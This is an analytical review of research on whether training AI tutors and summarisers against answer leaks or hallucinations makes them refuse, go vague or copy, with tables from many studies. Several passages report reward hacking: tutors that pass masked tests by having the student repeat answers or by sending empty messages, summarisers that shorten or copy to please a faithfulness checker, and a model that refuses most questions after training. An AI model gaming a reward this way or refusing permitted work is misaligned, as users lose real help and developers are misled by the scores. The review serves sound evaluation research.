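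Real students seem to do much better with LearnLM. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms that randomly assigned students who entered a tutoring chat to either an expert human tutor or LearnLM, with a human tutor supervising its messages. Students later solved new problems 66.2% of the time after tutoring by LearnLM, against 60.7% after tutoring by humans alone. The supervisors deserve some of the credit, and the classroom version of LearnLM may not have been one of the two in the table. Still, a model that mostly refused would probably have been of little use to the supervisors, and the trial is a strong reason not to conclude that a tutor is bad from a low gain with a simulated student.

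### Do later studies measure help?

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) used leakage as their main metric and left the quality of hints to future work.

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, did measure help, in two ways. They kept the earlier reward, with λ = 0.75, and added a term for the tutor's private reasoning. A judge scored this reasoning from 0 to 1 on how well the tutor considered the student and planned the teaching. Scores above 0.6 raised the reward, and lower scores reduced it. Their best tutor, an 8-billion-parameter model, also had a prompt based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out, and look back.

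They report each tutor's solve-rate gain, the share of its responses that leak, and the share that a judge considers helpful. With the Polya prompt, adding the reasoning reward lowered the leak rate from 21.4% to 17.2%. The gain rose from 27.5 to 29.4 points and the helpfulness rate from 76.6% to 77.6%. These changes are small, and the student was again a language model, but trivial avoidance would have lowered both the gain and the helpfulness rate.

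The helpfulness rate is less reassuring than its name suggests. The judge's instructions are mostly about style, like those of the helpfulness judge in the earlier experiment. The results for larger models, which Lee and colleagues gave the same Polya prompt but didn't train, show how far this can be from actual help:

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leak rate | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
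| Best trained tutor | 29.4 | 17.2% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 40% | 50% |

The judge found no leaks by GPT-5.2, and its student still gained 34 points, so a leak rate of zero doesn't have to mean refusal. But the judge found fewer than half of GPT-5.2's responses helpful, and rated it below Gemini 3 Pro, whose student gained only 8 points. Someone who saw only the leak and helpfulness rates could easily mistake GPT-5.2 for a tutor that often refuses.

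Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, instead enforced withholding from outside the model. The tutor serves two university courses on data structures. Before each reply, ordinary program code sets the maximum level of help on an eight-level scale, from encouragement with no new content to a complete working solution. The code uses the student's record of progress and never reads the student's message, so begging doesn't raise the maximum. A detector then strips out solution code, and a judge checks risky replies and can send them back for revision.

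Pisan counts blocking an honest student as a failure, arguing that students who are refused too often will go back to an unrestricted chatbot. The evaluation therefore measures both how often the tutor stays at or below the ceiling when scripted students press it for answers and how often the judge rejects a reply to a genuine request for help.

In the first run, the judge sent back 43% of replies to genuine requests, partly because the system gave strong students a low ceiling to make them work harder. When one of them got stuck on buggy code, the ceiling ruled out any useful hint. Measured compliance with the ceiling was 54%, but the real figure was about 77%, because the model that checked compliance didn't have access to the tutor's sources and rejected legitimate citations. Pisan raised the ceiling for strong students stuck on buggy code and fixed several other faults, including a tendency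 to invent citations. In the final run, the judge sent back none of the replies to genuine requests, and compliance was 100%.

Each run had only about two dozen scripted turns, so these figures are imprecise. Even if every turn had been a genuine request, a judge that sends back 10% of replies on average would have sent back none in about 8% of runs.

More importantly, neither measure covers what the student learns. Pisan acknowledges this and plans to test it in a controlled study. A tutor that only offered encouragement would stay below every ceiling and so pass the compliance test. It might also pass the other test, unless the judge marked it down for ignoring the teaching step assigned to that turn. One of the last fixes was an instruction never to name the bug when the ceiling is low. This may make students think harder or leave them stuck, and the evaluation couldn't distinguish the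 two.

### A tutor that learned to be vague

The closest thing to a direct observation of trivial avoidance comes from a Stanford course project, *RL-Powered Hint Generation for Adaptive Math Tutoring*. Ravindren (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) to write hints for school maths problems. One training method used pairs of hints and taught the model to prefer the one with the higher reward. The resulting model produced hints like "What do we know about the problem?", which reveal nothing and fit any problem.

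This is unsurprising given the reward. After weighting, the tutor lost 30 points for revealing the answer and gained at most 0.45 for using the problem's own numbers instead of staying generic. A specific hint therefore risked a large penalty for a small gain, at least for a model that wasn't good at telling hints from answers.

The reward also included 16 points if the student succeeded on the next attempt, which should have favoured useful hints. But in a separate run with a different training method, Ravindren found that the simulated student succeeded about 60% of the time after almost any coherent hint, and the model learned to write something short. A task reward can discourage empty hints only if the student's success depends on what the hint contains.

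I think this project is weak evidence because its figures are inconsistent. It gives the learning gain from the generic hints as 0.306 in one place and 0.487 in another. A model this small may also write bland hints because it can't write better ones, and Ravindren mostly blames its size. But the judge accepted 62% of the hints from a version that simply imitated expert hints, compared with 31% of the generic ones, so the reward is probably partly responsible too.

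### Telling too much is still the commoner failure

The evidence that training makes tutors refuse is weak. There is better evidence for the milder claim that tutors with similar leak rates can differ a lot in how much their students gain, and some evidence that removing the reward for solving makes this worse. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) reports a model whose leak rate was misleadingly low because 70% of its messages reached the student empty, but that model was untrained and had malfunctioned, not learned to avoid leaks.

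Tutors that say too much are much easier to find. In the tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, every general-purpose model leaked the answer in between 29% and 61% of dialogues, despite instructions not to. Rewards can also lead a tutor to say too much. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes early experiments with a tutor for groups of medical students. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to announce the diagnosis too soon.

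Even training a tutor not to leak answers may not prevent leaks. Macina and colleagues retested TutorRL-7B, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained to withhold answers, and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model it started from. They used a different judge and a stricter definition of a leak, which also counts hints that leave only a trivial step to the student, so the 83% isn't directly comparable with the leak rates in the first table.

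## How can one tell whether a tutor that withholds answers still teaches?

The most direct way is to test the students, but the result depends heavily on what the test contains and what the students can look at while they take it. Students who get too little help get stuck, and those who get too much learn nothing because the tutor has done the work. Koedinger and Aleven, who study computer tutors, called this the assistance dilemma in 2007. In the three-tutor example, the refusing tutor gives too little help and the telling tutor gives too much, but the telling tutor's student has the highest gain because the student could copy from the dialogue during the test.

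### Testing on a problem the tutor never discussed

Macina and colleagues designed a test that copying can't pass so easily. They built it into EDUARDO, a recipe for training maths tutors against a simulated student. One training dialogue works like this:

1. The researchers pair each problem with a variant that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant asks the same about 34,034, where the answer is 50.
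2. Before any tutoring, the student (again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) writes 16 solutions to the variant. The share it gets right is the pre-test score.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The student writes at most ten messages.
4. The software replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)". The student then writes 16 more solutions to the variant, with only its own messages to look back on. The share it gets right is the post-test score.

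The two scores give a normalised gain, which divides the student's improvement by the room it had to improve:

gain = (post − pre) ÷ (1 − pre) if post is higher than pre, and post − pre otherwise.

A student who goes from 4 correct solutions out of 16 to 7 has fixed 3 of its 12 failures, so the gain is 0.25. A student who starts with 12 correct solutions needs only one more for the same gain.

Two pass/fail checks, which Macina and colleagues call gates, then decide whether the gain counts. A judge reads the dialogue and votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. One gate rejects the dialogue if the tutor gives away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything or leaving the student only the arithmetic. The other rejects it for mathematical errors, for student mistakes that the tutor never flags, or if the tutor never engages with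 the problem. A tutor that refused everything should therefore fail the second gate every time. A rejected dialogue receives −0.2, however much the student improved.

The researchers had good reason to add such rules, because during development some tutors found ways around the test. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own messages, where the mask doesn't hide it. Others sent messages with no content and were credited with whatever gain the student made alone. This second trick is very close to being rewarded for refusing, but Macina and colleagues mention it only briefly and give no counts.

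### Telling and teaching can produce the same gain

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor several times, leaving out one part of the recipe each time to find out what that part does. They also used a model trained to recognise good teaching to compare the tutor's next message with the one a human teacher had written at the same point. The last two columns show how often this model rated the tutor's message as better in two collections of tutoring dialogues, MathDial and Eedi.

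| Version of the tutor | Gain on the variant | Hands over the solution | Preferred to teacher (MathDial) | Preferred to teacher (Eedi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 17% | 30% | 39% |
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

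Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain differed by only 0.02, well within the margin of error of about 0.04 for each gain. According to Macina and colleagues, the gain levels off at about 0.24 whether the student works out the answer or copies it. The new test removes the reward for telling but doesn't penalize it, so training doesn't push the tutor to stop.

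The ablation used one model size and one training run per version, so small differences between versions may be noise. The 30-point gap in handovers is probably too large to be noise. It's less clear that the gates improve the teaching itself, because the tutor trained without them did worse on MathDial but slightly better on Eedi.

Simulated student gain also does a poor job of ranking different tutors. Qwen3-14B, an untrained open model, gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 5%, yet their students had similar gains of 0.19 and 0.21. Macina and colleagues call simulated gain a weak instrument for comparing tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks.

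Retesting the student on the original problem, with the tutor's words still hidden, separates these two tutors much better. The gain is 0.20 for Qwen3-14B and 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because a student that is simply told the answer writes down little that it can reuse. But this test isn't reliable either, since the versions with and without the gates score almost the same on it, at 0.37 and 0.38.

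### An empty message can't leak

The untrained tutor in the first row of the table is the malfunctioning model mentioned earlier. Its leak rate of 17% is meaningless because 70% of its messages were empty. The model often used all its tokens on private reasoning and had none left for the student. Training reduced empty messages to under 4%, and the leak rate rose to 31% while the gain rose from 0.10 to 0.25. A developer who tracked only leaks would have concluded that training had made the tutor worse.

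Allowing for coverage reverses the comparison. The untrained tutor averaged 4.4 turns per dialogue, of which about 1.3 contained text, while the trained tutor averaged 8.2, of which about 7.9 contained text. For every 100 messages that reached the student, the untrained tutor leaked in about 13 dialogues and the trained one in about 4. The correction is rough, because a dialogue counts as one leak however often the tutor leaks in it, but the difference is large. The leak rate of the version trained without hiding the tutor's words needs the same caution. It is the lowest in the table, at 13%, but 27% of that version's messages were empty and 40% of its dialogues were cut short.

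The untrained tutor's student gained 0.10 after receiving barely more than one message per dialogue, whereas the three-tutor example assumes that a student gains nothing from a refusing tutor. Some of the gain may have come from the tutor's messages. The rest probably came from the student's own attempts, which it could still read during the post-test. The formula also adds a little because it scales up improvements but not declines, so even random variation produces an average slightly above zero.

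A tutor's gain on this test should therefore be compared with a silent tutor's gain, not with zero. TutorRL-7B, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained to withhold answers, had a gain of 0.13. If a silent tutor would score close to 0.10, TutorRL-7B barely taught this student anything that carried over to a new problem. The published results don't include a tutor that sends only empty messages, though running one would take little compute and its gain could be subtracted from every other tutor's.

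### Does the tutor help at the right moments?

Researchers can check whether the tutor made a good decision instead of testing the student. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, criticises existing tutoring benchmarks for rewarding the same behaviour in every situation. For example, MRBench penalises a tutor for revealing the answer, and MathTutorBench rates replies that give hints above those that give the answer away. Neither accounts for whether the student needed a hint at that point. The criticism also applies to the last two columns of the table above, because the model that made those comparisons comes from MathTutorBench.

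Their alternative, TutorMoments, starts from recordings of human tutors working online with American children in grades 2 to 7, almost always on maths. The preview release has 462 transcripts of sessions averaging 54 minutes. Twenty-seven experienced maths teachers read 122 of them and marked 1,536 moments where the tutor made, or should have made, an important choice. By majority vote, the teachers judged that 738 of these moments called for support and 260 called for more challenge, such as asking the student to explain a correct answer. The benchmark uses 260 moments of each kind.

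At each moment, a language model takes over from the human tutor and writes three messages, with another model playing the student. A third model then classifies what the tutor did. The support score is the share of support moments in which the tutor gave support without helping too much. The challenge score is the share of challenge moments in which it raised the demands on the student without helping too much. A third score measures how often the tutor avoided helping too much across all moments.

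Each model was tested with two prompts. The plain prompt contained only an instruction to apply knowledge of great tutoring, while the detailed prompt explained when to support and when to challenge. Each cell lists the plain-prompt result first and the detailed-prompt result second.

| Tutor | Support | Challenge | Avoids helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
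| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% → 83% | 8% → 79% | 44% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% → 88% | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% → 71% | 9% → 49% | 38% → 62% |
| GPT 5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, the models mostly helped too much and rarely challenged the student. The human tutors did no better, but *TutorMoments* (2026), the research institute Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, warns against concluding that AI tutors outperform people. The teachers were looking for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the sample is unfair to the human tutors.

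A refusing tutor would never help too much, so it would get 100% in the last column. It might also do well on challenge, because the list of tutor actions counts withholding help so that the student works alone as a form of challenge. Only the support score would reliably reveal the refusal, since a tutor that never helps would get 0%. The benchmark can therefore detect refusal only if developers look at the support score separately.

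A tutor can also score well on both support and challenge without adapting to the student. It has three messages at each moment, and Zhang and colleagues don't penalise it for giving a hint in one and asking for an explanation in another, so a tutor that always did both could score well everywhere. To check for this, they also measured how much each tutor's mix of actions differed between support moments and challenge moments. The detailed prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's challenge score from 21% to 83% but barely changed this difference. The model seems to have become more demanding in general, without getting much better at telling when to be demanding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's actions, however, came to depend much more on the situation.

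The challenge scores are also less reliable than the support scores. When checked against the teachers' own descriptions, the classifier found 90% of the cases where a human tutor gave support, but only 55% of those where the tutor challenged the student. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for challenge, they all agreed 63% of the time.

Macina and colleagues reran TutorMoments on 100 moments, with different models as the student and the judge. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48% on challenge, more than twice its earlier score, so absolute scores depend heavily on the setup. Comparisons between models may be more stable, because Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on support and lower on challenge in both studies.

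The rerun also gives better evidence about EDUARDO than the simulated gain does. With the plain prompt, training raised the largest EDUARDO tutor's support score from 60% to 96% and its challenge score from 31% to 44%, though neither skill was part of the reward. But the tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently, which had been a useful habit. Good tutors reduce their help as the student improves, and the student benefits over several problems. EDUARDO tests the student right after a single problem, so its reward can't capture that benefit.

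### Good decisions can add up to bad teaching

Scoring decisions one at a time causes problems when developers train on the score. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested this on lesson planning. They gave models short descriptions of a learner and asked for a sequence of five activities. For each activity, the model made five choices from fixed menus, such as how much guidance to give. They compared each choice with what learning theory recommends for that learner and averaged all 25 results into a score from −1 to 1.

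The researchers then trained an open model to do better on the cases where a leading commercial model had scored worst. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which were which, their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings for unaltered plans stayed the same.

The trained model learned to repeat the same best-scoring choices in all five activities. This maximizes an average of independent scores, because each activity is scored as if the learner hadn't changed since the first. A human reader sees that the lesson doesn't progress. Accounting for the order of the activities reduced the improvement in score but didn't eliminate it.

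This model planned lessons and never talked to a student, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a tutor would behave. But a tutor could exploit a similar score by asking "How did you get that?" after every message, which would leave the student stuck even if each question were reasonable on its own.

### Can simulated students stand in for real ones?

Both EDUARDO and TutorMoments depend on a language model behaving like a student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on language-model tutors, points out that sounding like a student is the weakest evidence that a simulation is good. The simulated student should also start with a realistic level of knowledge, make realistic mistakes, and respond realistically to the tutor. The review notes that a simulation could be good enough to rank problems by difficulty and still be useless for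 evaluating a tutor that teaches through questions.

Detecting refusal depends most on how the student responds to the tutor. If a simulated student improves about as much with a bad tutor as with a good one, refusing will look less harmful than it is. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in pilot tests, where their simulated students learned unnaturally well. They had tried to make the student realistic by showing it the whole original transcript, including what the real child said later. They now use the simulated student only to keep the conversation going, and score only the tutor.

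Macina and colleagues didn't ask their simulated student to act confused. Its mistakes are real failures of a fairly weak model, so it doesn't have to pretend not to know something. But they also told it in the prompt that it would do best by collaborating with the teacher. A child may give up or open another chatbot after three unhelpful replies, while this student will keep trying for as long as the dialogue lasts, which probably makes an unhelpful tutor look better.

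Adak and colleagues also warn about circular evaluations, in which the tutor does well because the simulated student and the judge happen to favour its style. This criticism could apply to TutorMoments, because Claude models played the student and did the scoring, and the two Claude tutors had the highest challenge scores with the detailed prompt. But in the rerun by Macina and colleagues, Gemini models played the student and the judge, and Claude Opus 4.8 still had the highest challenge score with that prompt, so favouritism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

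### What happened with real students

The field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest demonstration of why the test has to take place without the tutor. Its guarded chatbot gave hints instead of answers, and its control group used only textbooks and notes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an article from the researchers' university, gives the exam result for the guarded group as well:

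| Group | Practice, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded chatbot | 127% better | About the same |

Students with either chatbot did far better in practice than those with the textbook. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored lowest, which is strong evidence that it did their work for them at the expense of their learning. Students didn't notice this, and those who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

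The guarded chatbot's exam result is harder to interpret. The guardrails clearly prevented harm, but there is little sign that the chatbot taught anything the textbook didn't.

This makes the exam bad at detecting refusal. A chatbot that refused every question would leave students with their textbooks and notes, much like the control group, so they would presumably score about the same on the exam as students with the guarded chatbot. Practice results would distinguish the refusing chatbot from the guarded one, but they also made the ordinary chatbot look good. Showing that a tutor teaches requires a test that students take alone, on which its students outscore a group that had no tutor.

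*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared groups that received help from ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help. The difference between the two kinds of help wasn't statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that help works than that ChatGPT's help is better. It didn't test how much of the answer a tutor should withhold.

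Data from ordinary use can't easily fill that gap, because chatbots so rarely withhold anything. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, analysed 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university course on AI. They rated how directly each reply helped on a five-level scale, and more than 95% fell into two very direct categories, "Explaining" and "Solving". The level of help added little to predictions of students' scores on three later exams, once the researchers accounted for earlier achievement and for how the students used the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter, because the data contain very few examples of a tutor holding back.

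Few studies of tutoring with language models measure learning. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies, published mainly between 2022 and August 2026. In 76 of them, the researchers assessed the quality of the teaching, usually by rating what the tutor wrote. Only 10 measured what human students learned, and just one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the 88 were about other things, such as building better simulated students, but even among the 62 studies of tutors with an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured human learning.

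Human studies show mixed results. Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach, depending on the tutor's design, how much students engage with it, and when they are tested. A tutor called Ruffle&Riley made students more engaged, but they didn't learn significantly more in the short term than students who read the material. In a five-month trial in high schools, students did better on an unaided final exam when the system adapted the order and difficulty of their practice problems. That is encouraging, but the trial tested how to choose problems, not whether a tutor should give away the answers.

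## Can a summary or a long answer look accurate by saying less?

Summaries and long factual answers provide better evidence than tutoring because researchers can check a text against its source without testing a student. They usually check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports every claim in it. A model can avoid unsupported claims, often called hallucinations, by making fewer claims, making vaguer ones, or copying the source word for word.

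Here is an invented notice: "The library on Harbour Street will close on 3 May for repairs to its roof. The work will cost £240,000 and take six weeks. Readers can return books at the town hall." It contains five key facts: the date, the reason, the cost, the duration and where to return books.

| Summary | Claims supported | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|
| "The library shuts on 3 May for a £240,000 roof repair lasting eight weeks, and readers can return books at the town hall." | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
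| "The library on Harbour Street will close on 3 May for repairs to its roof." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| "A library will be closed for a while." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| (empty) | 0 of 0 | 0 of 5 |

Precision is the share of a summary's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of key facts that the summary includes. The most informative summary has the lowest precision because it gets the duration wrong. The copied sentence is useful, but its perfect precision is little evidence that the model can write accurate sentences of its own. The empty summary makes no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero and its score depends on a convention. It gets a perfect score on any metric that only counts unsupported claims.

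### Does faithfulness come from copying?

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) suspected that methods for making summaries more faithful mostly made them copy more of the source text. To check, they needed to know how faithful a summariser becomes from copying alone.

They used Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They split the training examples into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the article, and trained a model on each group. None of the four models was specifically trained to be faithful. People then judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. Plotting faithfulness against copying gives a trade-off curve, and a method that improves faithfulness by more than copying alone would should lie above it.

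The last column below estimates the curve's height at each method's level of copying, using straight lines between the four models.

| Model | Words found in the article | Judged faithful | Curve at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Trained on most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
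| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model fits worst, and DAE trains only on words that an automatic checker marks as factual. Both score three or four points higher than ordinary training, but neither lies above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying.

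The numbers support a slightly weaker claim. Loss Truncation copied 3.4 points more than ordinary training and gained 3.8 points of faithfulness, but on that part of the curve this much extra copying adds only about 0.6 points. Ordinary training was well below the curve, so there was room to improve without copying more. The comparison does show that training on a well-chosen quarter of the data works about as well as either method.

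Headlines can be made more faithful without more copying. The selector in the last row takes one headline from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a classifier labels faithful. Its headlines copied much less than those from ordinary training and were about as faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments instead of the classifier, 98% of the headlines were faithful, and only 63.6% of their words appeared in the article.

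### What happens when faithfulness is the reward?

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarisers directly on a faithfulness score. They used an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, to estimate the probability that a summary follows from its article. The reward combined the logarithm of that probability with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tried two weights for this penalty.

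The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories in which the reference summary is the story's opening sentence. The rest of the story fully supports that sentence in only about a fifth of cases, so a model trained to imitate these summaries also learns to make things up.

| Largest model (11 billion parameters) | Ordinary training | Reward, strong KL penalty | Reward, weak KL penalty |
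|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People find it fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People find it salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, summaries became 18% shorter and used more of the article's words, though they still rarely copied long passages. Human ratings improved anyway. Much of what the model had learned to add in ordinary training was unsupported, so saying less was often right. But the improvement was smaller than the classifier measured, since people rejected many summaries it accepted.

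Roit and colleagues also looked at 60 summaries where the classifier's verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced a detail with something broader in 13. One summary had said that two astronauts "landed in Florida", and the later version said they "returned to Earth". Another still reported that two people had been arrested, but no longer mentioned that it was on suspicion of manslaughter. Either change can remove an error, but it also makes the summary less informative.

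The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking. They suggest that a larger model can satisfy the reward without its summaries getting worse, and that the KL penalty works better when the starting model is larger.

Size isn't reliable protection, though. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model with 9 billion parameters, to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of its sentences that a checker found supported. Copied sentences nearly always pass, so copying raises the reward. If ρ is the share of copied sentences,

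reward = support rate of own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences).

Suppose the checker accepts 85% of the model's own sentences and 96% of copied ones. The model can then raise its reward from 0.85 to 0.96 by copying everything, without getting any better at writing accurate sentences. The real checker rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones, about the same ratio as in this example.

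| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

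An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Trained with the reward alone, the model wrote answers a fifth as long, copied most of them, and included far fewer of the expected answers. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model refused nearly two thirds of the questions.

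This is some of the strongest evidence that training for accuracy can produce refusal in a model that started out answering. The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over five datasets, the copying penalty raised Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate from 5% to 80%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 5% to 7%. Pham and colleagues ran each of these penalties once per model, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

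They also tested a reward that gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. Each sentence also gets its own advantage in GRPO, so an empty sentence no longer benefits from the good ones around it. On the same five datasets, Qwen3.5-9B wrote longer answers after this training, and its refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. The share of its own sentences that were unsupported fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. But the trained model also tries to answer questions that the passages don't answer, where refusing would be better.

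Other recent methods reward summarisers directly for content. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history. Parts of the history are reconstructed from the summary, and the reward is the precision plus the recall of the reconstruction, minus a penalty for length. An empty summary would avoid the length penalty but add nothing to recall. Rewarding content alone, however, can make summaries less accurate. In *MaxIM* (2026), a summariser rewarded for informativeness without a consistency term contradicted itself or its source in 6.5% of cases instead of 4.3%.

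### Counting true facts in a long answer

A long answer to an open question often has no single source, so researchers have to choose what to check it against. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits short biographies written by models into atomic facts (statements that each contain one piece of information) and checks them against Wikipedia. An answer's score is its precision, the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is the average score over the prompts it answered.

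Leaving unanswered prompts out of the score helps models that often decline. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and an older model, InstructGPT, scored 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none. Counting unanswered prompts as zero would lower the scores to 50.0% and 42.3% and halve the gap. Zero may be too harsh, since declining is better than making up facts about someone's life, but leaving these prompts out means models aren't penalized for declining.

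A model can also raise its accuracy score by stopping early. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were much less accurate than those near the beginning, probably because models start with the best-known facts and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Suppose 8 of a model's first 10 facts are right, but only 10 of the next 20. The full answer scores 60%. Stopping after 10 facts raises the score to 80% but gives the reader 8 true facts instead of 18.

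Two models can get similar FActScores even when one states far more facts than the other. In tests by Min and colleagues, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts and Vicuna's 46. They recognized this problem and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts next to the score.

### Adding recall with F1@K

Recall is harder to measure for an open question, because nobody can list everything a good biography should include. Wei and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024, as part of an evaluation method called SAFE. They chose a number K of true facts that would be enough for a complete answer. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later method that adopted their metric, gives the formula. If an answer makes T claims, of which S are supported, then

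precision P = S ÷ T,

recall R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1,

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Here is what it does to the biography above:

| Answer | Precision | F1@K with K = 20 | F1@K with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: 18 of 30 claims supported | 60% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Cut short: 8 of 10 supported | 80% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
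| One true claim | 100% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The single true claim ranks first on precision and last on F1@K for both values of K. The ranking of the longer answers depends on K. The full answer scores higher with K = 20, and the short one scores higher with K = 10.

K is often set from the answers of the models being tested. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. If most of the tested models give short answers, K falls and short answers look more complete. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that using a different set of models could change the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1. The problem goes away when the task fixes the content, as in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025),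 which gives the model a list of claims to include and sets K to the length of the list.

### Training long answers to be accurate

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for accuracy with rewards for completeness. For each question, they made a checklist of important claims that Wikipedia supported, drawn from several answers by the untrained model, Qwen2.5-14B. One part of the reward depended on how well an answer covered the checklist, and another on how likely each of the answer's claims was to be true. The precision, recall and F1@32 below are for LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers. The win rate is for another question set, LongFact, and is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

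| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall | F1@32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.8% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.51 | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 94.6% |

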